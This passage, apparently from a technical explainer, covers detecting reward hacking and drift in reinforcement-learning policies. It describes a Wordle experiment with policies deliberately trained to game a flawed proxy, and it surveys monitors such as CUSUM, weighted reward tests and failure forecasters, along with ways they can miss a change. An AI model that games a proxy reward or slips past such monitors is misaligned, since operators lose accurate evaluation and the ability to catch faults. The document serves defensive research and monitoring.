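| Similar player | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397–0.413 | 64% | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, did not hack | 0.382 | 0.396 | 48% | 2% |
| Worse player | 0.355 | 0.365 | 12% | 12% |
| Much better player | 0.492 | 0.492 | 3% | 1% |
| Higher proxy, true score unchanged | 0.563 | 0.504 | 0% | 12% |
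| Hacker, mild version | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0% | 16% |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0% | 15% |
| Hacker that rarely solves a game | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0% | 15% |

Low effective data showed that a policy had changed a great deal, but not whether the change was good or bad. In the first results, effective data fell to almost nothing for all three hackers and stayed high for two harmless policies. But in two further tests, it also fell below the author's 5% threshold for the much better player and stayed above it for the worse player.

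To separate hacking from mere distance, the author compared the hacker that solved more games with a harmless policy whose importance weights varied about as much. The author tested six statistics of the weights and estimates as possible alarms. To pass, a statistic had to track the gap between the proxy and the true score more closely than it tracked the variance of the weights, by a margin fixed in advance. None passed. The effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 in absolute value against the required 0.50. The author recognises that this test was weak, because the estimated gap depended on the same unreliable weights as the statistics.

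The share of rare guesses looks better in the table, and the author suggests using it to decide which policies to examine first. It was at most 5% for policies classed as harmless and at least 15% for the hackers. But the policy whose true score was unchanged had 12%, the same as the worse player, so an unusual style of play isn't necessarily harmful. A hacker that exploited the proxy with familiar words would presumably have a low share.

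Another, simpler check, not included in the six statistics, is whether the importance weights in the log average about 1. For the hacker that solved more games, the largest weight was only 64, and with so little effective data, the average must have been below about 0.32. Most of the games this policy would play were therefore missing from the log. An average far below 1 is a clear reason not to trust the estimate, even when the estimate happens to be close, as it was here.

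All these results come from one small model, one flawed proxy, one random seed for the off-policy estimates and games of at most six guesses. The author also trained the hackers to copy a script that collected yellow letters, because seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning had failed. A policy that learned the exploit gradually might have stayed closer to the log. In one of the failed attempts, the policy prolonged its games to an average of six guesses for a while, but it had stopped by the end of training. Testing only the final version would have missed this, which is another reason to keep a record of each version.

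### What an independent outcome measure adds and costs

Each Wordle policy was judged by playing new games and calculating a score that had not been its reward. The office also needs a measure other than the reward, such as a humidity meter or a regular survey of the people who work there. Such a measure can show whether a policy has changed for better or worse, which the distance between policies can't. If the log links the measure to individual episodes, analysts can also use it in off-policy evaluation in place of the proxy reward.

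A separate instrument is useful only if it doesn't share the reward's faults. A second chart based on the office thermometer, for example, would repeat its 0.2-degree error. OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o had a similar weakness, because users' approval was also part of the training reward.

A humidity meter would reveal the office's problem within days, but only because we already know humidity is the problem. A survey could pick up anything that makes people uncomfortable, including faults nobody had thought to measure, but it is much slower. Suppose the share of people reporting discomfort in a weekly survey rises from 2% to 3%. The engineers would need about 3,800 replies from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 200 replies a week, that takes 19 weeks. With a regret of 30 units a day,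 the building would lose about 4,000 units in that time. The real delay would probably be longer, because repeated replies from the same people contain less information than replies from different people.

Delay is a greater problem for a policy that keeps learning. At Composer's pace of one version about every five hours, an outcome that takes a month to appear would arrive more than 140 versions later. Engineers could identify the responsible policy from the version number in the log, but they would have only a few hours of data for each version. They could get more by pooling neighbouring versions or keeping one version running for a small group of users.

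Measuring the outcome directly also means letting the new policy act. In the Wordle experiment this took only computing time, but in a building or a hospital the policy's actions affect people. Engineers can limit the harm by starting with a few rooms or a few days. Choosing some cases for close inspection at random also helps, because inspecting only the cases an alarm has flagged would never reveal what the alarm misses.

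An outcome measure can also lose its independence when engineers use it to select policy versions. If they repeatedly choose the version with the best survey results, they are optimising for the survey, and may eventually get a policy that does well on it for the wrong reasons. Using the measure only to reject bad versions creates the same pressure, though usually more weakly. Some operators may therefore want to keep one measure out of both training and routine release decisions, and check it only occasionally.

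## Detecting drift while a policy is running

Operators can spot a change by reading the logs weeks after it happened. To find out sooner, they can run an automatic test after every episode or step and have it raise an alarm when it detects a change. The test's important properties are its delay, which is the time between a real change and the alarm, and how often it raises false alarms. Shortening the delay usually means accepting more false alarms.

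### Adding up small shortfalls

Suppose a policy's reward averaged 5 per episode in a reference period, with a standard deviation of 1, and the average then falls to 4. One poor episode is weak evidence of the fall, because an unchanged policy scores below 4 in about 16% of episodes. An alarm triggered by any episode below 2 would give a false alarm about once in 740 episodes, but it would take about 44 episodes on average to detect the fall.

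The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is faster because it adds up evidence from many episodes. After an episode with reward x, it updates a running sum:

S ← max(0, S + (5 − x) − 0.5)

Here 5 − x is the shortfall from the expected reward and 0.5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold of 5. If S starts at zero, rewards of 4.8, 3.9, 4.6 and 3.2 would take it to 0, 0.6, 0.5 and 1.8.

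While the policy is unchanged, the allowance lowers the sum by 0.5 per episode on average. The reset at zero keeps a run of good episodes from pushing the sum below zero and hiding a later decline. Once the average reward falls to 4, the sum rises by about 0.5 per episode, so it takes about ten episodes to reach 5.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of episodes before an alarm. If Δ is the drop in reward minus the allowance, and b is the threshold plus 1.166, all in standard deviations, the average is

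(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

or b² when Δ is zero. The table applies this to an allowance of 0.5.

| Drop in average reward | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 340 | 940 | 19,000 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 142 | 740 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 84 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and delays the detection of a one-point drop by only six episodes. Small drops lose more reward in total than large ones because they take longer to detect. With a threshold of 5, a two-point drop loses about 8 units of reward before the alarm, while a 0.25-point drop loses about 35. A false alarm can also come earlier than the average interval. With a threshold of 5, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 episodes.

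As in the flattery example, the reference has to stay fixed, because an expected reward recalculated every week would fall along with the actual reward during a slow decline. This rule counts only shortfalls, so it can't detect reward hacking that raises the score.

### Rewards within an episode

The simulated cheetah runs for 1,000 steps per episode, so waiting ten episodes can take a long time. Engineers might therefore prefer to apply CUSUM to the reward at each step. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) explains that this goes wrong because the usual calculations for CUSUM assume independent rewards with the same distribution. In the cheetah's episodes, the average and spread of the reward change over time, and rewards hundreds of steps apart are still correlated. If every episode began with a few slow strides, CUSUM would count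 them as a decline each time. One stumble could also lower many later rewards, which CUSUM would treat as separate evidence.

Adding up each episode's rewards avoids the problem, since episodes are roughly independent of each other. But the test can then run only at the end of an episode, and it weights all steps equally even though some are much more informative than others.

Greenberg and Mannor use a reference set of recorded episodes to estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of the reward at each step and the covariance between every two steps. Their main test calculates a weighted sum of the rewards X,

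s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where 1 is a vector of ones, and raises an alarm if s is too low. If the steps are uncorrelated, each reward's weight is 1 divided by its variance.

Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated steps, with variances of 1 and 100, and both rewards fall by 1. The plain total falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so it falls by only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum falls by about one standard deviation. The plain total would therefore need about 25 times as many episodes for equally strong evidence. In the simulated pendulum that Greenberg and Mannor tested, variances differed between steps by a factor of up to 100,000.

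If the rewards are normally distributed and all fall by the same amount, provably no test is more powerful than the weighted test at the same false-alarm rate. Without normality, the weighted test is still at least as powerful as the plain average, given enough episodes.

The threshold also has to allow for repeated testing, because a test that runs 40 times per episode has many chances to raise a false alarm. Greenberg and Mannor set it as follows:

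1. Pick whole episodes at random from the reference set and join them into an artificial run.
2. Apply the test throughout this run and record its most suspicious result.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Choose the threshold at which 5% of the artificial runs would have caused an alarm.

Picking whole episodes preserves the correlations within them. In simulated pendulum, cheetah and humanoid tasks, the measured false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes.

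The researchers then changed the environments without retraining the policies. One change raised the penalty for using the motors. The new tests detected this in every run, usually within a few episodes, while the plain average, CUSUM and an older multivariate test detected it very rarely. On the pendulum, the plain average missed the change even when the penalty tripled. A higher penalty lowers many rewards at once. The weighted test was designed for a similar situation, so this comparison favours it.

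The test failed when the pendulum's pole was longer. In that case, rewards fell mostly at steps with low weights and rose slightly at steps with high weights. A variant that tests for declines in only part of the episode also failed. Running that variant alongside the plain average and the older multivariate test was the most reliable choice, and this combination gave reasonable results in every scenario.

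The office controller would not easily meet the method's data requirements. Greenberg and Mannor used 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes, though they report reasonable results for the cheetah with 300. At one episode a day, collecting even 300 would take most of a year. The method also treats episodes as independent, but hot days often follow one another, so a heatwave could cause more false alarms than the artificial runs predict.

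### Comparing sequences of states

Other detectors ignore the reward and look for changes in how the system moves from one state to the next. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* treats each episode as a string of letters, one for each state. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

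Suppose a normal office day goes from cool to warm, hot, warm and cool again, written CWHWC. On another day the building warms up later, giving CCWHW. The two strings differ in four of their five positions, but their Levenshtein distance is only 2, because inserting a C at the start of the first string and deleting the C at its end produces the second. A delay therefore adds fairly little to the distance. If recent days are further from the reference days than the reference days are from one another, the building's dynamics may have changed.

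If the policy and environment are both deterministic and every episode starts from the same state, any new sequence is a sign of change. The paper studies the harder case of a partly random environment, and reports that edit distances can still distinguish drifted runs from normal ones at various noise levels. The method doesn't need the reward, the policy's weights or a model of the environment.

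The result depends on how engineers divide continuous readings into states. If states are five degrees wide, a 0.2-degree sensor error would almost never change a letter. If they are 0.1 degrees wide, two ordinary days would have hardly any letters in common. Dynamic time warping, another of the paper's measures, can use the numerical differences between readings while still allowing for delays. The method also requires a fixed policy, because updates from continued training will change the sequences even in an unchanged building.

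### The Information Digital Twin

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, measure how well observations and actions predict what happens next. They use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits, and mutual information, written MI, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another. For an observation S, an action A and the next observation S′, they define

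P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

P can't exceed 0.5, because the mutual information is at most H(S) + H(A) and at most H(S′), and the smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum.

The Information Digital Twin monitor sorts each reading into one of three ranges and, every 50 steps, calculates P over the latest 300 steps. It also tracks the remaining uncertainty about the next observation, the remaining uncertainty about the observation and action that led to it, and the difference between the two. It raises an alarm if any of these four measures moves more than three standard deviations above or below its normal average.

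Hafez and colleagues tested this on 21 trained policies for the simulated cheetah. They ran each policy under eight disturbances, such as 1% noise on its observations or 10% stronger gravity, for a total of 168 trials. For comparison, they applied the same three-standard-deviation rule to the reward.

| Measure | Detected | Median delay in windows |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four measures | 89.3% | 42 |
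| P alone | 73.2% | 74 |
| Difference between the two uncertainties alone | 69.0% | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

The comparison of 89.3% with 44.0% is between four measures combined and the reward alone. Comparing P alone with the reward is fairer, and P still does much better. For policies trained with PPO, however, each single measure was about as sensitive as the reward, and the monitor did better only because it combined four of them. The delay of 184 windows must exclude the trials in which the reward gave no alarm, which were more than half of the total.

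More seriously, Hafez and colleagues did not measure false alarms on separate undisturbed runs. Each trial continued for about 36,000 steps after the disturbance, long enough for 120 separate windows of 300 steps, and a single crossing of the limit counted as a detection. If the values were normally distributed and these windows independent, one measure would cross its limit by chance in about 28% of trials with no disturbance. At least one of four independent measures would do so in about 73%. The four measures here are related, which lowers that figure, but the windows overlap, which raises it. Chance crossings may therefore account for some of the 89.3% and some of the reward's 44.0%.

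Hafez and colleagues also report that P was close to one third for every policy, and interpret this as a loss caused by acting on observations. Too little data can produce the same number. If all 300 steps in a window had different observations and different actions, each entropy and the mutual information would be estimated at log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and P would be exactly one third whatever the policy did. Hafez and colleagues grouped the readings by body part to reduce this problem, but left a full check of their settings for later work.

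The monitor was tested in only one reinforcement-learning environment. All three authors work for the same company, Semarx Research, and the supporting results they cite from language models, image classifiers and a pendulum come from their own earlier papers. An independent test that includes undisturbed runs would be stronger evidence than more examples from the same group.

### Tests at every step

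The detectors described so far need data from hundreds of steps or several episodes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) compares two detectors that calculate an anomaly score after every step. PEDM predicts the next state with a learned model and uses the prediction error as its score. DEXTER, which the paper introduces, calculates statistics on the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values, and scores how unusual those statistics are.

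DEXTER is meant to detect errors that persist, like those from dirt on a camera lens. In one set of tests, the noise on the observations stayed the same size, but each error began to resemble the one before. No single prediction error was unusually large, so PEDM often missed the change.

A CUSUM rule was added to both detectors. It adds up each score minus the average score on normal data, and its threshold was meant to cause a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. The table shows the average detection delay in steps. Each range covers several kinds of change, and a missed change counts as a delay of one full episode, about 200 steps.

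| Change | Task | PEDM with CUSUM | DEXTER with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe change to actions or dynamics | Balancing a pole | 1.1–2.9 | 50.4–200.0 |
| Minor change to actions or dynamics | Balancing a pole | 76.3–200.0 | 42.1–48.2 |
| Severe change to actions or dynamics | Reaching with an arm | 52.7–201.0 | 52.1–129.9 |
| Minor change to actions or dynamics | Reaching with an arm | 199.3–200.8 | 44.0–53.7 |
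| Noise becomes correlated | Balancing a pole | 79.3–199.1 | 13.1–23.2 |

Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining PEDM and DEXTER because, in pole balancing, PEDM detects severe changes extremely quickly and DEXTER is better at detecting minor ones. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a fast alarm. For a severe change to the arm's actions, PEDM's scores separated normal from abnormal steps with an AUROC of 0.95, but its alarm took 197 steps.

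DEXTER's results for minor changes are puzzling. Its delay was 42 to 54 steps for all ten, across two quite different tasks, and was slightly longer for several severe changes. False alarms could be part of the explanation. As printed, the procedure for setting the threshold omits the reset at zero that the running detector uses. The sum with the reset is never lower than the sum without it and is often higher, so a threshold set this way would cause more false alarms than the intended 1%. A test on episodes without a change would settle the question, but the main results don't include one.

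Some faults show up only in a total over many steps. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a small drone that flies between four places, one of which has a charger. A program can learn how much energy the drone has typically used by the time it is at each place. If the battery is much lower than typical use would leave it, something is probably wrong. The drone needs to store only its current battery level, not its flight history. A single expected value doesn't show how large a difference would be unusual, so Zhang et al. also learn the range of likely values.

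### Failure monitors that keep learning

A detector trained before deployment can become outdated. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in robots that use cameras to follow spoken or written instructions. A failure monitor reads the policy's internal activations during an episode and estimates the risk of failure. It raises an alarm if the highest risk so far exceeds a threshold.

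Their monitor keeps most of its network fixed. After each episode, it learns whether the robot succeeded and recalculates only the weights θ of the last layer, by minimising

(recent prediction errors) + a · |θ − θ₀|²

where θ₀ is the original last layer and a sets how strongly the new weights stay close to it. Older episodes count slightly less. The penalty resembles the fixed reference policy in the flattery example, but its influence fades as outcomes accumulate.

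The threshold changes only after successful episodes, because an alarm can be false only if the robot succeeds. With a target of 10% false alarms, a successful episode with an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and one without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The increases and decreases balance when one in ten successful episodes has an alarm.

Jadhav and colleagues designed the monitor on one set of simulated tasks, fixed its settings, then tested it on five others. The lighting, object colours, camera position or wear on the robot changed every 60 episodes without warning. They also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, controlled by four different models, in which the task or the policy version switched without warning. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for ranking failed episodes above successful ones.

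| Test | Frozen monitor | Learning monitor | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks (main test) | 0.707 | 0.736 | +0.030 (−0.0004 to 0.063) |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.748 | +0.050 (0.017 to 0.081) |
| Another benchmark's disturbances | 0.781 | 0.802 | +0.021 (0.005 to 0.037) |
| Original tasks, new starting scenes | 0.719 | 0.752 | +0.033 (0.011 to 0.056) |
| Original tasks, different policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | −0.008 (−0.028 to 0.010) |
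| Real robot arms | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.121 (0.077 to 0.162) |

The learning monitor's gains in simulation were small. It ordered about three more pairs in every hundred correctly on the main test and showed no gain with a different policy. On the kitchen tasks, a simpler score for how unusual an episode looked reached 0.805, better than either monitor.

Learning helped more on real robots, but the gain took time to appear. In the first ten runs after a switch to a new task, both monitors scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the learning monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. Before any switch, the learning monitor scored lower than the frozen one, 0.56 against 0.62, because a few new outcomes added more noise than information. Operators usually know when they have given a robot a new task, so a fairer baseline is a monitor that starts over at the switch. It scored 0.613, about 0.04 below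 the learning monitor.

The false-alarm rate in simulation was slightly below the 10% target overall, but rose to 19–37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. There were too few real runs to measure it outside simulation.

If an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the episode would have succeeded. Jadhav and colleagues tested the effect of this by hiding the outcomes of about half of the episodes with alarms. The ranking hardly changed, but the threshold was still updated with every outcome. If every alarm stopped the robot, the only successes on record would be those without an alarm, and each would lower the threshold by 0.005, so the monitor would stop the robot more and more often. To prevent this, operators would have to let some episodes continue after an alarm, or have someone judge whether the robot had been about to fail.

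### What harmless changes do

Operators also need to know how a detector reacts to changes that don't matter.

| Detector | Effect of a harmless change |
|---|---|
| CUSUM on total reward | No alarm if the reward stays the same. A hot summer can cause one even if the policy does as well as anyone could. |
| Weighted reward test | Can cause an alarm even when the total reward rises, as it did with a shorter pendulum |
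| Edit distance | New opening hours change the usual sequence of states, which can cause an alarm |
| Information Digital Twin | Any large enough shift in predictability causes an alarm, including an improvement |
| PEDM | A freshly cleaned heat exchanger makes the old predictions wrong, which can cause an alarm |
| DEXTER | A new pattern of noise can cause an alarm even if the policy copes with it |
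| Learning failure monitor | May give extra false alarms until enough successes have raised the threshold |

Whether a change harms the policy's performance affects how to read the published detection rates. Hafez and colleagues count it as a miss when monitoring the reward raises no alarm for 1% noise, but an operator may not want an alarm if the policy compensates for the noise. Jadhav and colleagues included one nearly harmless change, recoloured walls, but left it out of their ranking scores.

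Engineers can remove some predictable changes before testing. In the office, they could subtract the reward that is normal for the day's weather and apply CUSUM to the rest. They could also use alarms from the more sensitive detectors only to prompt an inspection, and change the controller only if a measured outcome has become worse. This works for slow faults. A policy can also make changes harder to detect. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) show that the policy that earns the most reward may not reveal a change soonest. In their inventory problem, keeping the stock full reveals a change fastest, probably because sales don't show how many more customers would have bought something after a shop sells out.

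### Acting before the failure

The published delays can be compared with the time a failure takes by converting them to steps.

| Event | Steps |
|---|---|
| Walker's gap grows from 0.0001 to 1 | 57 |
| CUSUM on episodes of 1,000 steps, one-point drop | About 10,000 |
| Reward in the Information Digital Twin study | 9,200 |
| Information Digital Twin | 2,100 |
| DEXTER with CUSUM, minor changes | 42–54 |
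| PEDM with CUSUM, severe changes to pole balancing | 1–3 |

A test that runs only at the end of an episode can't stop a divergence that takes 57 steps. In the office, 57 steps take nearly five hours, so a person has time to respond, but a robot that takes 20 steps per second completes them in under three seconds.

Even a detector that checks every step has less than the full 57 steps to work with, because the gap is too small to measure at first. At the walker's growth rate, a gap that becomes detectable at 0.1 reaches 1 in 14 steps. A deployed robot also has no undisturbed copy to compare with. The diverging walker still obeys the same physics, so each of its transitions looks normal to a detector like PEDM. A useful detector has to predict whether the walker is about to fall.

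A simpler check is to set limits on the state and the action, such as a minimum height for the robot's torso or a maximum temperature for the chilled water, and test them at every step. The limits need a margin for the time it takes to respond. If the check and the switch to another controller take ten steps together, a gap that grows exponentially at a rate of 0.16 per step becomes about five times larger, so the check has to trigger by the time the gap reaches a fifth of what the robot can tolerate. Limits don't help against an attacker who makes false readings look normal, unless the check uses a separate sensor.

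When a check fails, a fallback controller can take over. In his own summary of the reward test, Greenberg gives the example of switching to manual control, and Nasvytis and colleagues mention a self-driving car that parks at the roadside. The fallback has to work from whatever state the failing policy leaves the system in. A controller that can keep a robot standing may not be able to save one that is already falling, so engineers should also test the fallback from such states.

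How readily a system should switch to its fallback depends on how much harm an unnecessary switch would do. If the fallback were the rule-based controllers from the cooling trials, a false alarm would only raise the energy bill slightly for a few hours, so engineers could set sensitive limits. For a robot carrying something fragile, an unnecessary stop may itself do damage. Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the policy, such as a minimum time on the fallback. Otherwise control could keep switching back and forth, which would be bad for equipment like chillers.

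Rollback, restoring an earlier version of the policy, is slower and helps only when an update made the policy worse. To check this, engineers can compare the two versions' actions on recent observations, as they would with a trusted policy. If the versions act alike, restoring the old one will probably achieve little. If they differ, engineers can restore the old version for a trial period, ideally with the fallback ready, because the newer policy may have left the building or robot in a state the older version never encountered.
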